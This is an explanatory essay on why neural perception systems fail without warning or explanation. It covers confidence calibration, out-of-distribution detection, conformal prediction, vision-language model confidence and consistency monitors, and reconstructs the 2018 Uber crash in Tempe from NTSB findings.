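# Why the failures of neural perception systems are hard to explain to users, and what transparency would require

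## Perception networks and the complaint about unexplained failures

A perception system turns sensor data, such as camera images, medical scans or lidar (laser distance readings), into statements about what is there. Most current systems use neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from examples rather than from a programmer. They sort photographs, find pedestrians for driverless cars and mark suspicious patches on X-rays. When they make a mistake, the output usually has the same form as a correct one, such as a label with a confidence score close to 1. Users often don't find out that it is wrong, or why. Research on this problem is mostly called explainable AI, and researchers disagree about what would count as solving it.

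### From pixels to a confidence

A computer represents a photograph as a block of numbers. A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels has three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, or 1.44 million in all. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a computer vision course lecture, calls the gap between that block and the word "cat" the semantic gap. Moving the camera slightly changes every number, even though the photograph still shows the same cat.

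An image classifier is a network that bridges this gap for a fixed list of classes. In a convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, the first layer consists of small filters, which are grids of weights. The Stanford CS231n course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give the example of a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours and so has 75 weights. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums, laid out by position, form a feature map, a new picture that is bright wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each layer has many filters and so produces a stack of feature maps. The network sets their negative values to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the stack. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges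 and blotches of colour, and those in later layers to larger patterns such as honeycombs or wheels.

The last layer produces one score per class. To score "cat", it multiplies the final features by a set of weights for that class and adds up the results. It does the same for every other class, using different weights. Newer designs differ mainly in their middle layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, but it also ends by computing a weighted sum of features for each class (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*). One common transformer computes 1,000 class scores from 768 features.

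Training adjusts the weights step by step until the scores fit the labels on a large collection of example images, so nobody picks the weights by hand. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a competition in labelling photographs, had 34,944 adjustable numbers in its first layer alone.

Scores can be of any size, and negative too. A function by the name of softmax turns them into numbers between 0 and 1. If the scores for n classes are z₁ to zₙ, then

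confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

In the Stanford lecture's worked example, a photograph of a cat gets a score of 3.2 for "cat" and scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two wrong classes. Exponentiating the scores gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so this network would mislabel the cat with a confidence of 0.87. Training penalizes this answer by the negative logarithm of the 0.13 assigned to "cat", which is 2.04, and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. After training, there is no label to compare with, and the network outputs the 0.87 uncorrected.

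The formula uses only the gaps between scores. A lead of 1.9 points makes one class almost seven times as probable as another. The confidences also add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so a classifier whose only classes are cat, frog and car will divide its full confidence among those three when given a photograph of a teapot.

Other perception systems, called detectors, have to locate objects as well as name them. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) describes DETR, a family of transformer-based detectors in which one output layer gives each candidate object a softmax distribution over the classes and another gives the four coordinates of a box around it. The confidence score applies only to the class, and there is no separate score for the box's position.

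A depth estimator outputs a distance for every pixel. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) distinguishes metric estimators, which work in units such as metres, from relative ones, which preserve order and proportion but leave the scale undetermined. A single image does not determine scale, since scenes of different sizes can produce the same picture, so the network relies on cues learned from its training data. The simplest estimators output distances without any measure of confidence.

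Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. They typically use softmax too, but to choose each next word or word fragment, so the probability it produces reflects the wording of the answer at least as much as the scene.

A perception network's output often goes to another program. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose detector processes about 30 camera frames a second and feeds an object tracker, while a planner makes new motion plans about ten times a second. Nobody reads the individual outputs, and people ask for an explanation after the drone has hit something.

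### The complaint and its argument

Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, presented a method that uses the gradients of a class score to mark the image regions that count towards it. The result is a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the picture. They introduced it with a complaint. Today's intelligent systems, they wrote, "fail spectacularly disgracefully, without warning or explanation", and the user is left with incoherent output and no idea why the system produced it. The passage is only a few sentences long, and its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

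1. Deep networks do not decompose into parts that people find intuitive, which makes them hard to interpret.
2. Consequently, when they fail, they give neither a warning nor a reason.
3. People need reasons if they are to trust such systems and let them into everyday life.
4. So we must build "transparent" models, which can explain why they predict what they predict.

Older expert systems applied written rules. In a hand-designed vision pipeline, each stage had a clear job, such as finding edges or matching outlines, so an engineer could trace a wrong answer back to a stage. By contrast, a deep network learns its layers together, and nobody assigns a job to any of them. Selvaraju and colleagues see this as a trade-off for better performance.

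The "consequently" in step 2 is too strong. In 2014 Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already complained, in almost the same words, that vision systems fail abruptly without warning or explanation, in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*. (Devi Parikh is an author of both papers.) They were writing about vision systems in general, many of which, such as some programs that estimate vanishing points, learned nothing from data. If these systems could fail just as abruptly, the opacity of deep networks cannot be the whole cause of such failures.

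Step 2 also combines two claims that should be separated. The first is that the recipient gets no warning, at the time, that the output is likely to be wrong. The second is that no one gets an explanation of why the system produced that output. A system can have either defect without the other, and fixing one may not help with the other.

Zhang and colleagues developed a method that warns when a vision system is likely to fail but doesn't explain why. They ran the vision system on a set of images, recorded how well it did on each, and trained a second, simpler model to predict that performance from general properties of the image such as colour, texture and lines. The second model then estimates whether the vision system will fail on a new image, without looking inside the system or running it. It picked out frames with strong shadows or bad exposure for a ground robot. The robot can skip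 those frames, but nobody learns what the vision system would have done with them.

Research on the missing warning soon followed. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which appeared in the same month as the Grad-CAM paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) observed that classifiers "often fail silently". Their example is a diagnostic model that confidently labels difficult cases instead of flagging them for a person. They proposed softmax confidence as a first detector of errors, because it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The problem remains ten years later. Shin and Kim describe deployed vision models whose predictions are accepted automatically above a confidence threshold, so errors above the threshold go unnoticed.

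A neural network can be almost certain that an image shows something that isn't there. In the revised version of *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2019) tested a network on a photograph of a dog and a cat. Its confidence was 0.4 for "boxer" and 0.2 for "cat". After they added noise too faint for a person to notice, its confidence in "airliner" rose to 0.9999.

Heatmaps can help explain a network's mistake, but they don't warn the user that it has made one. Selvaraju and colleagues used the correct labels to find images that a network had misclassified, then drew heatmaps to study those mistakes. Some of the odd predictions turned out to be understandable. A user with a single image and no correct label can't identify a mistake this way.

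A warning can also partly explain a failure. In *Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) imagined a face recognition system that warns users in advance when it is likely to fail, for instance if the image is blurry or the face is not frontal. Users would learn where the errors cluster, but not what goes wrong in the computation.

The passage offers little defence of steps 3 and 4, and introduces its conclusion with "it is clear". People rely on many devices that they could not explain, because of the devices' track record, and for some uses a dependable warning would be more useful than a reason. Even if trust does require reasons, an engineer with the training data and the logs might supply them better than the model could. The passage offers a reasonable research programme, but its argument does not establish that self-explaining models are the only way to give users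 what they lack.

### Three stages, and a purpose they omit

Selvaraju and colleagues also argued that the purpose of transparency depends on how AI compares with people at a task. Where AI is much weaker, explanations help researchers identify failure modes and decide where to focus their work. Their example was visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about a picture. Where AI is on a par with people and reliable enough to deploy, as they judged image classification to be when there is enough training data, explanations help establish users' trust. Where AI is much stronger, as in chess or Go, explanations let people learn from the machine how to make better decisions. These examples reflect their judgment of AI in 2016.

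The revision of the paper replaces the first version's unqualified references to trust with "appropriate trust and confidence". Appropriate trust means relying on a system where it is right and not where it is wrong. The change is an improvement because a persuasive explanation can raise trust in a system that does not deserve it.

The list omits accountability. The revised paper mentions fair and ethical outcomes in connection with biased training data, but does not assign them to a stage. They would be hard to place, because the scheme sorts purposes by how the machine compares with people, and the duty to answer for a harm does not depend on that comparison. Someone injured by a driverless car is owed an explanation whether the car drives better or worse than people do.

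### Who asks "why?"

The Grad-CAM passage describes only a puzzled user, but at least four kinds of people ask why a perception system did what it did, and they want different things.

A developer wants to know what to change. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same source but poorly on a gender-balanced test set. Heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles, which it had learned to do because 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and the retrained network did better on the balanced test.

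A user has to decide whether to act on an output. For example, a radiologist whose software reports "no fracture" with a confidence of 0.97 needs some sign of whether this scan is among those the software gets wrong. The history of the training data is of little help with that decision.

A person affected by a perception system's failure may never have used the system. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) gives the example of an insurance company that uses an AI tool to decide whether to sell policies and at what price. Suppose the tool grades roofs from aerial photographs. A client whose premium doubles will want to know whether the tool mistook a shadow for damage, and how to contest the result. The paper counts the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the client all as users, which is too broad a category. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial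 Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey, separates decision-makers, who need to trust the system appropriately, from affected groups, who want recourse.

Someone investigating a failure needs its true cause. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) describes a hypothetical autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Those in charge would ask which features of the image led to the error. They would also ask how training produced a model that uses those features, because the answer may show where else the model will make the same mistake.

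These demands can conflict. Sheh and Monteath say that an explanation the user will understand and accept may make for a better user experience than the true one, provided it fits the behaviour the user is likely to observe. They require the true reason for forensic work. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may call for rigorous documentation that conflicts with the simplicity end users look for.

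The four are roles, and one person can hold several. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews that cast doubt on the assumption that the groups are clearly distinct. It also lists the groups in IEEE P7001, a transparency standard from an engineers' association: end users; the wider public and bystanders; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. The list does not include developers, who come first in the Grad-CAM scheme.

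Because different people ask about failures, we need to distinguish transparency, interpretability and explanation. A system is transparent to a given person, for a given purpose, if they can get the information they need about how it produces its outputs. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings. An explanation answers a particular "why?" question about one output or a pattern of outputs. Interpretability is one way to achieve transparency, but a safety certifier may get what the job requires from test results and records of the training data, even if nobody can understand the weights. Full access to a network doesn't guarantee transparency, interpretability or an explanation. Sheh and Monteath point out that one can print all of a network's weights and activations, but that nobody could understand the printout for any but the most trivial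 problem.

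## Confidence scores and why they fail as warnings

Confidence scores are unreliable warnings because a network often gives high scores to wrong answers, especially on images unlike its training data. The network already computes a score for every image, and wrong answers do tend to score lower than right ones. But if a hospital accepted every reading with a score above 0.9 and sent the rest to a radiologist, the radiologist would not see the mistakes that scored above 0.9.

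### How confidence grows without evidence

Since softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, anything that widens the gaps raises the confidence. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the scores 2, 1 and 0, so its confidence in the top class is 0.67. Suppose also that the network has no bias terms (constants added to a layer's weighted sums) and uses ReLU, or rectified linear units, which set negative sums to zero. If every pixel value is multiplied by 5, every layer's output also grows by a factor of 5. The scores become 10, 5 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.99, even though the network has learned nothing about such inputs and the image contains no new information about its class.

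Most networks do have bias terms, but far from the training data these stop mattering. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the following. For almost every input x, and for any ε above 0, there is a factor α and a class k such that

confidence in class k at input αx ≥ 1 − ε

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, the scores follow a single linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class. As α grows, the point αx moves outward in a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, each score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the score with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches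 1.

The theorem applies only to networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or a close variant. It excludes vision transformers because their attention layers multiply features together, so the scores are not linear within a region. It also requires that no region's V have two identical rows, since two classes could then stay tied however large the input grows. Hein and colleagues think it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce such a tie. The theorem holds for "almost every" direction, meaning that any exceptions together take up no volume. The inputs must also be free to grow without bound.

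Pixel values can't do that, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test what happens in practice, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network gave it a confidence of 0.999. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits and 28.1 for one that reads house numbers. They then clipped the scaled noise to the valid range of pixel values. In all four networks they tested, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 0.95. Real photographs of the wrong kind had a milder effect. A network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on new pictures from those classes and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, for which it had no class.

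The airliner from the Grad-CAM paper is a different sort of extreme case, because the altered photograph of a dog and a cat was very close to an ordinary one. It was an adversarial example, an image changed slightly on purpose to mislead a network. The network's confidence in "airliner" was 0.9999 and its confidence in "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, so the two scores were some 46 points apart. Selvaraju and colleagues' heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals, so the network's features apparently kept much of the information about them. Ordinary camera noise is very unlikely to cause such an error, but the example shows that no confidence threshold is safe against someone who wants to get past it.

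### Calibration and how to measure it

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so nobody can check a confidence of 0.8 on one image. Researchers check many at once. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, then, about 80 should be correct. The usual measure of how far a network departs from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

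ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Say a network makes 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. In the first group, 42 are right, so the accuracy is 0.70, which is 0.20 below the confidence. In the second group, 22 are right, so the accuracy is 0.55, which is 0.05 below the confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the predictions: 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

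A low ECE does not make a score useful as a warning. The network above is right 64 times in 100. If it attached a confidence of 0.64 to every prediction, its ECE would be 0, but the score would not distinguish mistakes from correct answers. For a score to work as a warning, wrong answers must get lower scores than right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that carries no information, 1 for a perfect score, and 0.58 for the network's original scores. Relabeling the network's two confidences as 0.70 and 0.55 would reduce its ECE to 0 but leave its AUROC at 0.58.

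### Image classifiers since 2017

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were overconfident. On small photographs in 100 classes, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 0.05. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 0.17. In their explanation, once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training penalty further only by raising its confidence, and a large network has ample capacity to do so.

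Four years later the trend had stopped. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 models and found that some of the newest and most accurate, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. Their calibration also worsened less on blurred, pixelated and otherwise corrupted images. The researchers caution that ECE results can depend on the number of bins used, which for one family of networks determined whether the more accurate models came out as better or worse calibrated.

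Later classifiers err in the other direction. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer designs were underconfident on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. When the researchers corrupted the images, the newer networks' ECE improved because accuracy fell faster than confidence, which offset the earlier underconfidence. The lower ECE is therefore no sign that the networks had detected the corruption.

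Even these results may not carry over to a hospital. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. "Neural networks are overconfident" was a fair summary in 2017 but is now too simple, and anyone who deploys a classifier has to measure its calibration on images like those it will be used on.

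### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can give two kinds of confidence score. A developer with access to the model can read the probabilities of the words in its answer, and anyone can ask it to state its confidence as a number. For many commercial models, only the second is available.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared models' stated confidence with their word probabilities on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. He degraded the photographs in six ways, including blur, glare and low light, at three levels of severity. The stated confidence of one small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in each of the 19 conditions. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly worse than guessing, while its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its word probabilities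 by 0.06.

The word probabilities did much better in milder conditions. On photographs with strong glare, where the model made 13 mistakes, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for the stated number. The paper's headline comparison, 0.92 against 0.49 on clean photographs, deserves less weight because the model's accuracy there was 0.99, with only one mistake. Neither score was much use in severe low light. The title's claim that these models "know" when they are wrong therefore holds only when the pictures are reasonably good.

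Both of the models Ferdous tested were small, but larger ones have similar trouble. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether models could tell real photographic evidence from synthetic. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7, which it did far more often. Since 29% is worse than chance on a two-way question, a user who relied on the model most when it was most confident would have done badly. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy fell less, from 72% to 55%.

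*Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) tests more directly whether confidence depends on the image. The researchers added more and more noise to the part of the picture that held the answer, and the models' confidence stayed nearly level. Some models will confidently describe an image they were never given.

Training can improve the stated number. The method in *VL-Calibration* (2026) teaches a model to give one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested it on ten sets of questions, mostly mathematical problems with diagrams. For the larger of two models the average ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.08, and the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77. (Another comparison in the same paper puts the original model's ECE at 0.28, so the size of the gain is uncertain.)

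Yang and colleagues then tested what affects the improved confidence score. Before answering, the model writes out what it sees and how it reasons. When the researchers blocked the model's access to this text as it stated its confidence, the score rose slightly on average. When they planted one false observation in a description, such as a wrong count or colour, the score hardly changed. It also did not reliably fall after the model had written "wait" or "let me recheck". The researchers suspect that a model can learn how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty and report that rate.

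This evidence against the score is weaker than it looks, because the model could still see the image and the question, and its confidence may reflect those directly. An AUROC of 0.77 is also a real gain for someone deciding which answers to check. But a score of 9 out of 10 doesn't mean that the model has checked the description and reasoning printed above it.

### Remedies and their limits

The easiest repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized. It divides all the scores by one number T, the temperature, before softmax. With T = 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. A T below 1 raises confidence. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled images not used in training. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network makes the same mistakes as before.

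| System and test images | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, small photographs in 100 classes (Guo and colleagues) | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet (Hekler and colleagues) | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet (Hekler and colleagues) | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, clean food photographs (Ferdous) | 0.090 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, the same photographs in severe low light (Ferdous) | 0.650 | 0.756 |

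Temperature scaling assumes that new images will resemble those used to choose T, and the last row shows how it can fail when they don't. On clean photographs the model was slightly underconfident, so the best T was 0.5, which raised its confidence. When Ferdous applied the same T to dark images, it raised confidence from about 0.87 to about 0.98, though the model was right only 22% of the time. Hekler and colleagues also found a smaller effect of this kind. At the two highest levels of corruption, scaling worsened the calibration of EVA, one of the newer classifiers.

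Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch images unlike those the network was trained on. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists it among the treatments for the risk that an unfamiliar object makes a driverless car's perception fail. The simplest detector flags every image whose confidence is below a threshold. When Hein and colleagues tested the ten-class network on house numbers, which were unfamiliar to it, a threshold low enough to accept 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

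They then retrained the network to give low confidence to noise images and to anything close to them. The share of house numbers that got through fell to 12%. For photographs of other everyday objects and animals, which look much more like the training pictures, the share only fell from 72% to 71%. Unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones are hard for the network to detect, and people can't easily spot them either. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers define "out of distribution" by a model's training data, on a scale with little relation to what people find hard to see. This kind of detector also doesn't flag ordinary mistakes on familiar images.

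The hospital in the opening example uses abstention, which means that the system gives no answer when its confidence is low and a person takes over. The right confidence threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a referral. If it is five times as bad, the system should accept an answer only when the chance of being wrong is below one in five, so the threshold should be 0.8. Of the 100 predictions above, the system accepts the 60 with a confidence of 0.9. At that confidence, about 6 of them should be wrong, but 18 are. Those 18 mistakes are as bad as 90 referrals, so it would have been better to refer all 60 cases.

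Better calibration would have exposed the poor trade-off, but it isn't always worth losing accuracy for. Minderer and colleagues compared a more accurate network with a slightly better calibrated one, and the more accurate network was the better choice as long as the system abstained on no more than 70% of images. Abstaining also requires someone to take over the decision, and a drone in flight may not have anyone. If confidence doesn't drop, as with Ferdous's dark photographs, the system won't abstain. He recommends checking image quality before images reach the model, much as Zhang and colleagues' failure predictor did in 2014.

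Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, replaces the single answer with a set of answers and comes with a mathematical guarantee. In its common form it works like this:

1. The developer sets aside n labelled images that the network did not train on. For each, the developer computes 1 minus the network's confidence in the true class.
2. The developer sorts these n values. For a target of 90%, the cut-off q is the value at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 999 images it is the 900th smallest.
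3. For a new image, the system outputs every class whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

The set then contains the true class with a probability of at least 0.9 for any network, however badly calibrated, though a poor network will produce large sets. This guarantee requires only that the new image and the set-aside images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as when all are random draws from one source.

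The guarantee applies only to average coverage across all images. Suppose that 90% of a car's images come from daytime and 10% from night, and that the sets contain the right answer for 98% of the daytime images but only 18% of the night ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90, so the guarantee holds even though the system is useless at night. A developer can calibrate separately for day and night, but only if someone has thought of the distinction. No method can guarantee this coverage for each individual image while keeping the sets small enough to be useful, unless it assumes more about the data.

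A set of classes can still be a better warning than a single confidence score. With a cut-off that admits every class scoring above 0.15, the original photograph of the dog and the cat yields a set containing both "boxer" and "cat", so the user can see that the picture is ambiguous. The altered photograph yields only "airliner". Someone chose that image to cause an error, so it is not exchangeable with the others and the guarantee does not cover it.

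### What a perfect warning would leave out

Suppose someone overcame all these limits and built a warning light that came on for every wrong output and for no right one. With two classes, building it would be as hard as classifying perfectly, since the user could switch to the other answer whenever the light came on. With a thousand classes, the user would learn that "airliner" is wrong, but not what the picture shows.

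For a radiologist deciding whether to rely on one reading, a reliable warning that the reading may be wrong is nearly all that matters, and an explanation would add little. The same warning is less useful in a driverless car. If it comes at speed, the car must still either brake or keep going, without correct information about what is on the road.

The developer would know exactly which outputs had failed, and might work out the reason from those. With the doctors and nurses, the flagged pictures would have been largely female doctors and male nurses, and a developer could have guessed the repair without a heatmap. For other failures, the flagged outputs are less informative. In Ferdous's severe low light, the warning would have appeared for 78 photographs out of 100. The model's owner would learn not to use it in the dark, but not whether to fix it with darker training pictures, a better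 camera or a different network.

The insurance client whose premium doubled would have proof that the roof grade was wrong, which may be enough to get the money back. That proof would not establish whether the tool had mistaken a shadow for damage, or whether the insurer could have found the fault before using the tool. An investigator has to answer both questions, and the warning is only a starting point.

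## Incoherent outputs and the Tempe crash

Conflicting labels, like low confidence scores, can be a sign that a perception system is wrong. If a system labels the same object a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at the next, at least one label is wrong, however high their confidence scores. Software can detect this conflict without having the correct label. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. For more than four seconds before the crash, the car's software kept changing its label for her, and no part of it treated this as a problem.

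### What counts as incoherent

An output is incoherent if it contradicts the system's other outputs or makes no sense to a person who sees the same scene. It may contradict an earlier output, as with the object labeled a vehicle and then a bicycle, or a simultaneous one, as when a car's lidar network detects a truck where its camera network detects empty road. It may also contradict what any onlooker sees, like the label "airliner" for the photograph of a dog and a cat.

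An output can be wrong without being incoherent. If a network reports "no fracture" on a scan with a hairline crack, the error is consistent with everything else the system has reported, and most people looking at the scan wouldn't find it odd. Coherence also doesn't show that an output is grounded, meaning that it depends on the sensor input it is supposed to describe. Some vision-language models describe images they were never given, and these descriptions can still be perfectly consistent.

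*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs that check a model's outputs for incoherence. One flags a vehicle that vanishes from a video and reappears too soon, another flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily, and a third flags a lidar detection with no matching camera detection. None took more than 60 lines of code. The researchers examined 50 randomly chosen alarms from each program, including programs for television news and heart recordings, and found a real model mistake in at least 88% of them. Some mistakes ranked around the 94th percentile of confidence, so a confidence threshold would have missed them. These figures measure how often an alarm is right, but not how many mistakes go unflagged. For example, a network that gives an object the same wrong label in every frame won't trigger a check for changing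 labels.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) expresses such expectations in a formal logic, so that a computer can check them against a recorded drive. One example requires a system to assign a class within one second of detecting an object and to keep it until the object disappears. Real detectors break this rule easily. In a clip from a standard driving dataset, one had relabeled a cyclist as a pedestrian by the third frame, so the researchers suggest a looser version that requires the right class in four frames out of five. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), other monitors learn from data what is normal, such as the usual size of a bounding box at each place in the image.

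### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, at 39 mph (63 km/h) as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the car to test an automated driving system, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from data the car had recorded. The timeline below comes from its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

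| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | Lidar detects her as a new object, with no known speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane | |
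| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; an alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

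The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed a little, but only because its route included a right turn ahead.

"Other" and "unknown" both mean that the system can't identify the object, so a change from "other" to "vehicle" could be an improvement rather than a contradiction. Switching back and forth several times in about a second is harder to justify, and "vehicle" and "bicycle" can't both be right. An onlooker would have seen a woman walking with a bicycle the whole time, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian.

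### Why a new label erased her movement

The system predicted an object's path from a goal typical of the object's class and from its tracking history, the list of places where the system had already detected it. The goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along the lane, while "other" objects had no goal. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using that history and treated the object as new.

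A single position does not show which way an object is moving. Suppose an object is 8 metres to the left of the car's lane, and one second later it is 6.6 metres from the lane. The two positions give a speed of 1.4 metres per second towards the lane, so the object will arrive in under five seconds. With only the second position, the software cannot calculate that the object is moving. After most of the label changes in Tempe, the system predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. It detected her repeatedly as she approached, but did not predict that she would be in the car's way until she was partly in its lane.

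Even a steady label might not have been enough for the system to predict the crossing. When it briefly kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted travel along the left lane, based on the goal it assigned to those classes. A constant but wrong "vehicle" label would have let it build up a history of sideways movement, but it is unclear whether that history would have outweighed the goal. A constant "pedestrian" label would probably have worked better. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reported that the system could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a narrower limitation. The system did not assume that pedestrians would cross elsewhere, but it could predict such a crossing from their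 observed speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring deceleration greater than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. The system then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. This gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the system would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

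Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But because of the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, so even without the pause the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph. The two limits and the rule against braking merely to soften a crash mattered at least as much as the one-second pause.

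Volvo's own emergency braking system had no such restrictions. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, the system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

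### No failure to report

The NTSB investigators wrote that the driving system "did not report any sensor or system failures during the crash trip". Its procedure was to sound an alert and hand control to the operator if a sensor malfunctioned or the data recording broke down.

No component failed by its own standard in the last six seconds before the crash. Radar and lidar both detected Herzberg, the classifier gave only labels it was allowed to give, the prediction software followed its rule for new objects, and the brakes stayed within their limits. But no component was designed to check whether the sequence of labels made sense.

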